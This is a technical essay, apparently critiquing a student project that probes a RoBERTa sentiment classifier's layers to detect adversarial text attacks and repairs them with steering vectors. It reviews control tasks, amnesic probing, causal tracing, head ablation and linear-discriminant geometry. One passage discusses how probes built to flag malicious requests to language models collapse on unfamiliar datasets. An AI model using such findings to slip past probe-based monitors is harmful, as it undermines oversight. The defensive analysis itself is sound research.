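Researchers who study grammar in language models face a similar problem, because a probe may score well by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognizing the word and recalling its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

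selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammar task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points better on the real task, and it could have reached that score largely by memorizing.

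Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to probes using the identity of the word as a clue, which is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the word vectors. A layer may therefore have the highest accuracy because the probe can identify words more easily there. However, Voita and Titov's message length, another possible correction, favoured the first layer on similar labels.

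As another baseline, Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the result scored 96.3%, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the random network, about 11 points lower than for the second layer, so the probe on the trained layer probably relied much less on recognizing words.

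Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because the best strategy for one is pure memorization, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task. That score would make the probe count as unselective, although another test had shown the opposite. The paper explains that hidden states may contain information that helps with the control task, in which case the score does not measure the probe alone.

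A more basic limitation for adversarial text is that a probe can have high selectivity without detecting anything about the classifier's mistake. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the target property. But the hidden states also encode that "odoriferous" is a rare word, so a probe that relies on rarity would have high selectivity too.

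The control task also needs changing when the label belongs to a whole text. Each text occurs only once, so a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that applies to held-out texts. The control score would be about 50% at every layer, and selectivity would rank the layers exactly as accuracy does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a comparable case. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. To account for this, the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperform this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

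A defender could group adversarial and benign reviews by word rarity and predicted sentiment, then shuffle the adversarial and benign labels within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can use only the differences between groups. Subtracting its accuracy at each layer from that of a probe trained on the true labels would indicate how much of the layer's accuracy comes from something other than word rarity and predicted sentiment.

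### The project's two control models

The students probed CANINE, which processes text one character at a time, as a control for the TextFooler data because they expected TextFooler to have little effect on it. Their control for the DeepWordBug data was a RoBERTa with random weights.

The CANINE control can help rule out the flipped prediction as what the probe detects. TextFooler built its examples by querying RoBERTa, so many of them probably do not fool a different model. A probe on CANINE, which processes the same altered sentences, would then have to rely on the text itself, and its accuracy would estimate how well rare words, awkward phrasing and changed meaning separate the two sets. If the probe on RoBERTa were ten points more accurate, the gap might come from RoBERTa's wrong predictions, but it might equally come from RoBERTa representing rare words in a form that logistic regression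 can use more easily.

The randomly initialized RoBERTa has learned nothing about language or sentiment, but it still has RoBERTa's tokenizer. A misspelled word breaks into several fragments, each with its own random vector, and a probe can learn that some fragments are more common in adversarial texts. The probe's accuracy on this model estimates how much the tokens alone reveal. If the probe does better on the trained classifier, training must have helped, but general pretraining could be enough, because it can teach a model to represent misspellings differently from correctly spelled words. Probing a pretrained RoBERTa without the sentiment fine-tuning would test this. Each control is also worth running on both attacks, since the random model would show how much of the TextFooler signal comes from the tokens.

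A more direct control uses the same classifier with different texts. The texts in the usual adversarial set are both altered and misclassified. To separate the two properties, the defender could add altered texts that the classifier still labels correctly, such as failed attacks and random synonym swaps, and unaltered texts that it mislabels. If the probe flags altered texts whatever the classifier predicts, it is detecting alteration. If it flags misclassified texts whether or not they were altered, it is detecting error, which is closer to what the defence needs. Yoo and colleagues also discarded failed attacks in their main experiments, though they note that including them would be more realistic.

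### Probes that learned the style of a dataset

Near-perfect probe accuracy can be misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of seven language models to tell malicious requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets, but it collapsed on malicious requests from other datasets. A probe on the largest Llama model fell from 99.4% to 0.4%, so it classed almost every malicious request as harmless.

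Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes were detecting. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, so high accuracy did not require the hidden states. Next they replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When the researchers also paraphrased the requests, accuracy on two of the datasets recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how malicious requests are phrased in particular datasets. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so they could recognize harmfulness even though the probes did not rely on it.

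The choice of layer made little difference. In three models, probes on the first, middle and last layers all scored at least 94% on familiar data and at most 46% on an unfamiliar dataset. For the smaller Llama model, the middle layer beat the last layer by 0.1 points on familiar data but was 10 points worse on the unfamiliar data, so choosing between them by probing accuracy on familiar data would have favored the layer that generalized less well.

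Two things limit the comparison with attacked reviews. The malicious and harmless requests came from different collections, whereas an attacked review starts as a review from the same dataset, so differences in style should be smaller. The unfamiliar test sets also contained only malicious requests, so a score near zero might partly reflect a badly placed cut-off. The probe's direction could still rank malicious requests above harmless ones, and an AUROC on mixed data would show whether it does. Even so, the naive Bayes test is easy to copy and gives the defender a version of Garg's floor, the score that simple features of the text already achieve.

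### Evidence for a shared signature

None of this refutes the first premise. Attacks could share a property, even one as simple as unnatural wording, and several detectors work on attacks they have no examples of. Mozes and colleagues built one that replaces rare words with more common synonyms and flags the text if the classifier's confidence drops sharply. In the comedy sentence, it restored both "smart" and "sweet", and the prediction returned to 99.9% positive. On SST-2, it caught 65.6% of successful PWWS attacks while wrongly flagging 11.4% of unaltered texts.

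Yoo and colleagues used hidden states instead. They took the classifier's last-layer vectors for its ordinary training texts, reduced them to 100 dimensions, excluded outliers and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class. Their detector flags a new text as adversarial if its vector is improbable under the fitted distribution. They compared this density detector with the frequency detector and with fluency, measured by the text's probability under GPT-2. The AUROCs below are for RoBERTa on SST-2, the model design and dataset used in the 2024 project. The BAE attack uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context.

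| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency under GPT-2 | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.653 |
| Word frequency | 0.737 | 0.864 | 0.600 |
| Density of hidden states | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.806 |

The density detector did best on all three attacks without training on any of them, which is good evidence that attacked inputs have something in common in the last layer. But improbable inputs need not all lie in the same direction from the normal region. If attacked inputs scatter on all sides of it, subtracting a single vector would not bring them back.

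What the density detector picks up also depends partly on when the attack stops. Most attacks end as soon as the prediction flips, which leaves the hidden state in the sparse region between the classes. Yoo and colleagues made two attacks continue until the text was further inside the wrong class. On longer film reviews, the density detector's AUROC fell by about 0.03 to 0.05, while the scores for frequency and fluency rose, probably because the attacks had to change more words. The attacks therefore leave at least two signatures, one in the wording and one in the position of the hidden state, and a stronger attack can strengthen the first while weakening the second.

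The most accurate of the recent detectors relies on the text's wording. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a model trained to identify words that another model has swapped into a sentence, to find the five most suspicious tokens. It then masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. Across four word-level attacks on three datasets, its AUROC was between 0.965 and 0.989, without using attacked examples or the classifier's hidden states. Masking also often restored the original prediction. For example, an attack caused the classifier to label a sports story as science and technology, and after masking the classifier labeled it as sports again with 98% confidence. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word substitutions leave consistent traces of unnaturalness, whichever classifier is attacked.

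Their result is evidence that word-level attacks on fairly long texts leave a signature. They left out misspellings, arguing that spell-checkers often catch them, and did not test SST-2, whose sentences have a median length of 16 words. IMDb reviews, one of their three datasets, have a median of 161. A word is less likely to seem out of place in a short sentence because there is less context around it, and every detector that Yoo and colleagues tested on both datasets was worse at detecting TextFooler attacks on SST-2 than on IMDb.

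Biju and colleagues came closer to testing whether a trained detector works on new attacks. Their detector, which uses BERT's attention patterns, reached 90.7% accuracy on SST-2 when trained on all 11 of their attack types. When trained on three quarters of the types, it scored 82.7% on the unseen types and 80.7% on the full test set. Because these two scores are so close, Biju and colleagues attribute the overall drop mainly to the smaller training set. That is plausible, but the 11 types include several forms of synonym swap and four forms of typing error, so an unseen type usually resembled some in the training set. When the detector was trained on only a quarter of the types, its accuracy on unseen ones was 57.8%, not far above chance.

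The students could have run a stricter test, because they had one classifier and two attacks that leave very different traces in the text. They would train a probe on TextFooler and benign inputs at every layer, test it on DeepWordBug and benign inputs, and then repeat the procedure with the attacks reversed. Both sets would need equal numbers of originally positive and negative reviews, so that the predicted sentiment does not reveal which inputs were attacked. Reporting AUROC as well as accuracy would distinguish a direction that fails to transfer from a cut-off that only needs adjusting.

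A probe that relies on rare synonyms should score well on TextFooler in the early layers and lose most of its accuracy on misspellings. If both attacks leave a common sign of the classifier's error, accuracy on the unseen attack should rise in the later layers, where the two kinds of alteration have had the same effect. Accuracy on TextFooler and accuracy on the unseen attack could therefore peak at different layers. Then the students' rule would choose the layer that best reveals features specific to one attack, and a defender who wants protection "against any attack" would have reason to prefer the layer where accuracy on the unseen attack peaks.

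## Information that is present and information that the classifier uses

The third premise of *Harnessing Internal Representations* is that the classifier's error depends on what the probe detects. Even if a probe at layer 10 detects odd synonyms perfectly, removing that information there can correct the label only if something above layer 10 uses it. Researchers have known for some years that networks hold much information that they don't use.

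### Four meanings of "where"

A claim that a network represents a concept at some layer can mean that the network first computes the concept there, that a linear probe detects it most easily there, that later layers get it from there, or that removing it there changes the output. These can be true of layers that are far apart, as a made-up example shows.

Let a 12-layer sentiment classifier have hidden states of only two numbers. The first is a sentiment score, and the output head labels the text positive if the final score is above zero. The second number is 1 if the text contains an odd synonym and 0 otherwise. A positive review that an attacker has altered passes through the network as follows:

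- After layer 3, the state is (1, 0).
- Layer 4 recognizes the odd synonym and adds 1 to the second number, which gives (1, 1).
- Layer 5 adds nothing.
- Layer 6 subtracts twice the second number from the first, which gives (−1, 1).
- Layers 7 to 12 add nothing, and the output head labels the review negative.

Residual connections carry information forward unless a layer cancels it. The second number is therefore still 1 at layer 10, although no layer after 6 uses it. A probe for altered text scores 100% at every layer from 4 to 12. Setting the second number to zero after layer 4 or 5 leaves layer 6 with nothing to subtract, so the review keeps its correct label. Setting it to zero after layer 10 gives (−1, 0), so the classifier still labels the review negative.

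| Question | How to measure it | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the network first compute it? | Find the layer where a probe first succeeds | Layer 4 |
| Where is it easiest to read linearly? | Compare probing accuracy across layers | Layers 4 to 12, all tied |
| Which later layer uses it? | Change the input of one layer at a time | Layer 6 |
| Where does removing it change the output? | Remove it and run the remaining layers | Layers 4 and 5 |

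A steering vector could still correct this review at layer 10, but for a different reason. If all the attacked reviews were originally positive, the mean difference at layer 10 is (−2, 1), and subtracting it restores the state to (1, 0). The correction comes entirely from adding 2 to the sentiment score, and the change to the second number has no effect. The same addition would also make the classifier label an unaltered negative review with a score of −1 as positive.

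In real networks, later layers may overwrite what earlier ones added. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained probes that could weight all of a model's layers. The learned weights mostly formed smooth curves, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models gradually add and remove useful information. Information may therefore fade after its last use, but the transformer architecture doesn't force it to.

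### What probes find in networks that don't need it

Early BERT researchers were already concerned with the difference between information that a probe can read and information that the model uses. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the layers where BERT handles different kinds of linguistic information, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They trained a series of probes on the 24-layer version of BERT, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each added layer improved the score. They also trained a probe that could weight all the layers and examined the weights it learned.

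Both measures put the tasks in roughly the same order, with parts of speech early and coreference late, but at different layers. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The gains come closer to showing where information first becomes available, while the weights come closer to showing where it is most useful to a probe. Neither measure tests how BERT uses the information, and they warn that observing a pattern does not reveal this.

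Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One group was trained on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision, and a second group was trained on the same number of ordinary examples. They then probed both groups for the tense of new sentences.

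For one network design, the tense probe was 82.8% accurate on the network whose task did not require tense and 82.9% accurate on the ordinary one. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the comparison with four designs and three properties, and probe accuracy was never more than 2.7 points higher on the ordinary network. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on general text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same design.

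Pretrained word vectors were only part of the explanation. In an artificial task, the networks had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance, although less accurately when the networks had smaller hidden states.

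These networks were older and simpler than transformers, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa is in a similar position. It probably learned about rare words and misspellings during pretraining, and the sentiment task did not require it to detect attacks. A probe for attacks should therefore do fairly well whether or not the classifier uses what the probe detects.

### Removing a property

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a property is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the directions it relied on by projecting every hidden state onto the remaining dimensions. They repeated this on the projected states until a new probe did almost no better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of BERT on the altered states.

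Deleting directions can hurt a model's performance whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for four properties at BERT's last layer. BERT had to predict the word at each position with that word visible in the input, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

| Property | Probing accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
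|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start and end, yet removing that information didn't hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties in the experiment, probing accuracy didn't correlate significantly with importance for the task. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can easily detect.

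The random control matters most when a property takes up many directions. To remove grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7%. Deleting as many random directions reduced accuracy to 12%, so most of the drop came from the number of directions deleted.

They also removed properties at each layer in turn, which is close to the defender's problem. When BERT could see the word, a probe could detect its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points more than with the random control. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. A probe could detect the part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so choosing a layer by probing accuracy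 would have missed the peak in harm around layer 3.

If removing a property has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the method deletes only what a linear probe can detect. Later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what remains. When the word was not masked, removing part-of-speech information at one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 points. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special tokens unchanged, but a test on a classifier would have to include the classification token.

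A defender could adapt the method by removing, at each layer, the directions that separate attacked reviews from unaltered ones. They would then count how many attacked reviews regain their correct label and how many unaltered ones lose theirs, and repeat the test with random directions as a control. If removal at the layer where the probe is most accurate changes almost nothing, subtracting a vector of similar size along the same directions will probably change little too.

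Evidence is mixed on whether models use the information that probes find. Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*, contrasts amnesic probing with an earlier experiment on subject-verb agreement by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model then did better on examples designed to test agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. Belinkov also cites a study in which models were more likely to rely on a property if a probe could extract it easily. More recently, researchers steering speech models have changed a probe's output without changing the behaviour it was supposed to track. Probing can therefore suggest which properties a model might use, but a separate test is needed to show that the model uses each one.

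### Locating a fact and changing it

One alternative to probing is a causal method such as activation patching, which runs a network on two inputs, copies some internal values from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined a version called causal tracing, which researchers had used to find where language models store facts.

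One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, but only 0.001 after they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". Causal tracing then copies values from the clean run into the noisy run at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (p_patched − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

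If copying raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, for example, the effect would be 0.5.

Hase and colleagues tested whether a large tracing effect at a layer meant that the layer was a good place to edit the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, stated correctly, and edited them with a method called ROME. ROME changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They then compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for that fact at that layer.

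The tracing effect barely helped predict editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13.

ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the finding also held for other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task closely resembled causal tracing, with the same noise in the input and the same correct answer as the target.

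Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has accumulated at others. They conclude that finding where a model carries a fact during normal operation, as causal tracing does, is a different problem from finding where an edit would be most effective. They changed weights to edit recalled facts rather than subtracting a vector to change how reviews are classified, but the distinction applies to steering too. For example, a vector at layer 5 might correct an error that normally arises at layer 8.

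The result of patching a classifier also depends on which tokens the researcher copies. Suppose the original and altered reviews have the same number of tokens. Copying the original hidden states of all tokens into the altered run at any layer restores the original prediction, because the layers above then compute from the original states. If the output head uses only the classification token, copying that token's state at the last layer also restores the prediction, so a patching curve for that token always reaches full recovery at the last layer, regardless of the attack. At earlier layers, copying only that token may not restore the prediction, because the other tokens can still pass on the effects of the altered words.

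### Attacked toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for causal locations in encoder classifiers under attack. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic text, separately on Jigsaw (comments written by people) and ToxiGen (machine-generated statements about minority groups). Their attack used the classifiers' gradients to choose replacement words. For example, changing "observations" to "terms" in "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" changed the prediction from toxic to non-toxic.

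Each attention block in these models has 12 heads, which mix information from other tokens in different ways, so a 12-layer model has 144 heads. Furniturewala and Zubiaga replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and recorded how the loss and accuracy changed. They did this on ordinary inputs to find the heads that support correct classification, and on successfully attacked inputs to find the heads that contribute to the errors. They number layers and heads from 0, so layer 9 is the tenth layer.

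| Classifier | Most important head on ordinary inputs | Accuracy lost without it | Head whose removal helps most on attacked inputs | Accuracy gained without it | Gained without the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | Layer 9, head 5 | 5.0 points | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 points | 84.9 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Layer 6, head 1 | 11.6 points | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 points | 76.7 points |
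| BERT, ToxiGen | Layer 11, head 2 | 0.6 points | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 points | 34.1 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | Layer 4, head 1 | 0.5 points | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 points | 38.9 points |

The locations are stable. Heads chosen on half of the attacked inputs worked equally well on the other half, to within one point. For each model, the same head came first on both datasets. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the stability to the architecture, but both classifiers of each type started from the same pretrained weights, which could explain the stability just as well.

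It is less clear whether zeroing a head repairs the classifier, because the attacked set contains only inputs that the classifier got wrong. Accuracy therefore starts near zero and can hardly fall, and any change that pushes predictions towards one class will correct some of these errors.

On Jigsaw, the class proportions make this a serious problem. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked 583 toxic comments and 6,817 harmless ones, and the attack on RoBERTa succeeded 2,415 times. Even if the attack succeeded on every toxic comment, at least 76% of the successes were harmless comments that RoBERTa now labelled toxic. A useless classifier that called everything harmless would therefore score at least 76% on these successfully attacked comments. RoBERTa scored 71% after they zeroed one head and 77% after they zeroed five. For BERT, the useless classifier would score at least 88%, while BERT itself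 scored 85% after they zeroed five heads.

Another of their experiments supports the same explanation. They zeroed RoBERTa's top two heads and varied the share of toxic comments in the attacked set. Accuracy rose by 87.1 points when 10% of the comments were toxic but by only 9.9 points when 90% were. Accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average of the accuracies on its two classes, so these figures imply that the change corrected about 97% of the attacked harmless comments and almost none of the toxic ones. Zeroing these heads would therefore do little against someone who disguises abuse as a harmless comment.

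The same reasoning applies to the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs. The abstract reports a loss of no more than 0.6 points, but zeroing layer 6, head 1 alone lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by 11.58 points on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. The 0.6 figure matches results for the top two heads on Jigsaw's natural mix, where only 7.9% of comments are toxic and a classifier that labels every comment harmless is right 92.1% of the time. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the mix of ordinary comments, the loss rose from 1.7 points when 10% were toxic to 36.9 points when 90% were. By the same arithmetic, RoBERTa lost about 41 points on toxic comments and gained about 3 on harmless ones.

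They describe these heads as selective detectors of toxic content, which fits the figures well. Zeroing such a head removes evidence for the label "toxic", whether it comes from an attack or from real abuse. The effect is much like that of the steering vector in the two-number example, which corrects an attacked positive review by pushing every review towards "positive".

The ToxiGen results are smaller but better evidence of repair. The figures for the top two heads imply that BERT recovered about 34% of the attacked harmless statements and 14% of the toxic ones, and RoBERTa about 26% and 40%. A fixed push towards one class couldn't have recovered statements from both. But attacked inputs often lie close to the boundary between the classes, where almost any disturbance might return some of them to the correct side. Zeroing the chosen head reduced the loss more than zeroing any other, which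 suggests that the location matters. A random change of the same size at the same layer would be a useful control.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2, a 32-layer language model that labels text safe or unsafe. The ten heads that mattered most for ordinary ToxiGen inputs were all in layers 7 to 14. None of them was among the ten heads whose removal helped most on attacked inputs, and four of the top five in that second group were in layers 0 and 1. The part of a network that supports correct decisions may therefore be a poor place to interrupt an attack. The study did not measure how zeroing the vulnerable heads affects this model's performance on ordinary inputs.

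They trained no probes, so their results can't show whether the probe-best layer would have been near layer 9 in BERT or layer 6 in RoBERTa. Training a probe at every layer on the same attacked inputs, with balanced classes, would test this and take little compute. Even if the layers matched closely, the defender would still have to choose whether to intervene below or above the vulnerable head. Below it, the defender would need to remove whatever the head responds to, while above it the defender would need to cancel what the head has added. These are different changes to the hidden state, and a probe could score well on either side of the head.

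## The probe's direction and the mean difference

Even if the classifier relies on the property that the probe detects, the defender still has to remove that property by subtracting a vector. *Harnessing Internal Representations* assumes, as its fourth premise, that the mean difference isolates the property. But the probe's weights, which determine the ranking of the layers, usually point in a different direction from the mean difference. A layer can therefore rank first because of a direction that the defender never adds or subtracts.

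### Why the two directions differ

Let δ be the mean difference at one layer. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a table with 768 rows and columns that records how much each number in the hidden state varies among inputs of the same class, and how each pair of numbers varies together. Projecting a hidden state h onto a direction w gives a single score, wᵀh, which is the weighted total that logistic regression computes. The two classes' average scores differ by wᵀδ, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The discriminability index along w is the ratio of the two:

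d′(w) = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

For bell-shaped classes, this again corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(d′/2). A good probe will accept a smaller distance between the means if that reduces the spread by more. At the highest d′, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which requires Σw to point the same way as δ. The best direction is therefore

w* ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

The direction Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within each class, is Fisher's linear discriminant, and its d′ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds the same direction on average if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. A probe trained on few examples can find a different direction. Sadeghi and Becker point out that with fewer examples than dimensions, the classes may be perfectly separable in the training data. Logistic regression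 with almost no penalty on large weights then tends towards the direction with the widest gap between them. The probe here has 768 dimensions and only a few hundred attacked reviews to train on, so the discriminant is an idealized version of it.

The mean difference δ ignores the spread Σ. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), it coincides with the probe's direction only when the spread is the same in every direction. Strictly, it is enough for δ to lie along one of the spread's principal axes, but there is no general reason to expect an attack's δ to do so.

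### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and tried to infer from the weights which parts of the brain were involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned against this inference. The weights are a filter that extracts a signal from the recordings. They differ from the pattern, which is the change the signal makes in the recordings.

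*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two channels. The first records the signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, and the second only the interference, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1), with equally large weights on both channels. But the signal changes only the first channel, so the signal's pattern is (1, 0).

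Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may still need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. A suppressor can get the largest weight. In the more general version in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), the second channel contains no signal, but it gets three times the weight of the first when the interference is three times as strong in the first channel as in the second.

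The same situation could easily arise with attacked text. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises with rare words, which both attacks and technical subjects introduce, and another tracks only how technical the subject is. A good probe would subtract the second number from the first. A defender who steered along the probe's weights would therefore change how technical the review appears, even though the attack did not change that.

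Haufe and colleagues also showed that multiplying a filter's weights by the covariance of the data gives its pattern. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that this method gives a suppressor no importance in a two-feature example. Sadeghi and Becker apply the formula to the discriminant and get a result proportional to δ, so the mean difference is the pattern that belongs to the best linear filter. Haufe and colleagues note that a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates. A defender who wants to undo a change is in a similar position, so the students had good reason to steer with the mean difference. The mismatch comes from using the filter's accuracy to choose the layer.

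### A layer that probes better and separates worse

Two made-up layers show what can go wrong. Each hidden state has two numbers, each with a variance of 1 within each class. At layer A, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.95 and the attack raises the first by 1. At layer B, they are uncorrelated and the attack raises the first by 2.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
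| Best probe direction | (1, −0.95) | (1, 0) |
| d′ along the probe direction | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy along the probe direction | 94.5% | 84.1% |
| d′ along the mean difference | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy along the mean difference | 69.1% | 84.1% |

The second number at layer A has the same average in both classes, but it predicts most of the variation in the first. Once the probe subtracts that predicted variation, the remaining standard deviation is √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, so a shift of 1 is easy to detect. Probing accuracy is ten points higher at layer A, so choosing by accuracy selects A. But along the steering vector, the classes overlap heavily at A and much less at B.

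Steering along the probe's weights wouldn't fix the problem at layer A. Moving an average attacked input along them until its probe score matches the benign average takes it from (1, 0) to about (0.47, 0.50). Almost half of the attack's shift remains, and the second number has changed even though the attack hadn't affected it.

Deleting the two directions also has different effects. If the defender deletes the probe's direction at layer A, a new probe can still reach about 60% on what remains. Deleting the mean difference leaves only the second number, which doesn't distinguish the classes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* makes the general point that removing the filter (here, the probe's direction) disables one detector, while removing the pattern (the mean difference) removes the linearly readable information. This helps explain why Elazar and colleagues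 had to repeat their deletions with new probes.

A score that matches the steering vector is d′ along the mean difference:

d′(δ) = δᵀδ / √(δᵀΣδ)

To measure how well the mean difference δ separates the classes, the defender projects every hidden state onto δ, then divides the distance between the two classes' average scores by the standard deviation within the classes. This should be done on inputs that weren't used to compute δ. Even two small samples of the same kind of text have different averages by chance, and δ partly reflects that chance difference, so reusing the same inputs would overstate the separation.

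This score is still not enough to choose which layer to steer, because that depends on what the layers above compute. If they use only the first number, subtracting the vector moves that number by one standard deviation at A and two at B. If they compute the first number minus 0.95 times the second, as the best probe does, subtracting it moves the result by 3.2 standard deviations at A, and layer A may be the better choice after all.

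The directions can also agree in practice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to find steering vectors for honesty and compassion that closely matched the mean difference at every layer. This may be because they had only 50 training scenarios for each trait. With so few examples, an ordinary penalty on large weights can pull logistic regression towards the mean difference. A defender can check for agreement by computing the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical. At layer A, it is 0.73.

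### What averaging leaves behind

The students also claim that averaging over many inputs cancels everything irrelevant, but it cancels only what has the same average in both sets, and the average sentiment may differ between them.

Suppose a hidden state has a sentiment axis, where the sign of the score decides the label, and a separate adversarial axis. The benign set is balanced, with half of the reviews at +3 and half at −3, all at 0 on the adversarial axis. The attacked reviews are all at 1 on that axis. Attacks have flipped 70% of them from positive to negative, so these lie at −3, and have flipped the other 30% to +3. The benign average is (0, 0) and the adversarial average is (−1.2, 1), so the steering vector is

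v = (−1.2, 1)

The larger component is sentiment. Collecting more data won't shrink it, because the average converges on −1.2 as the sets grow.

Subtracting v once moves the attacked reviews at −3 to −1.8 and those at +3 to +4.2, so no label changes. At three times the strength, the first group reaches +0.6 and regains its positive label, while the second moves further into the wrong class. The defence then repairs 70% of attacks only by pushing every review towards "positive". It would also mislabel every unaltered negative review, moving it from −3 to +0.6. The students' repair rate of almost 80% could come from the same kind of push.

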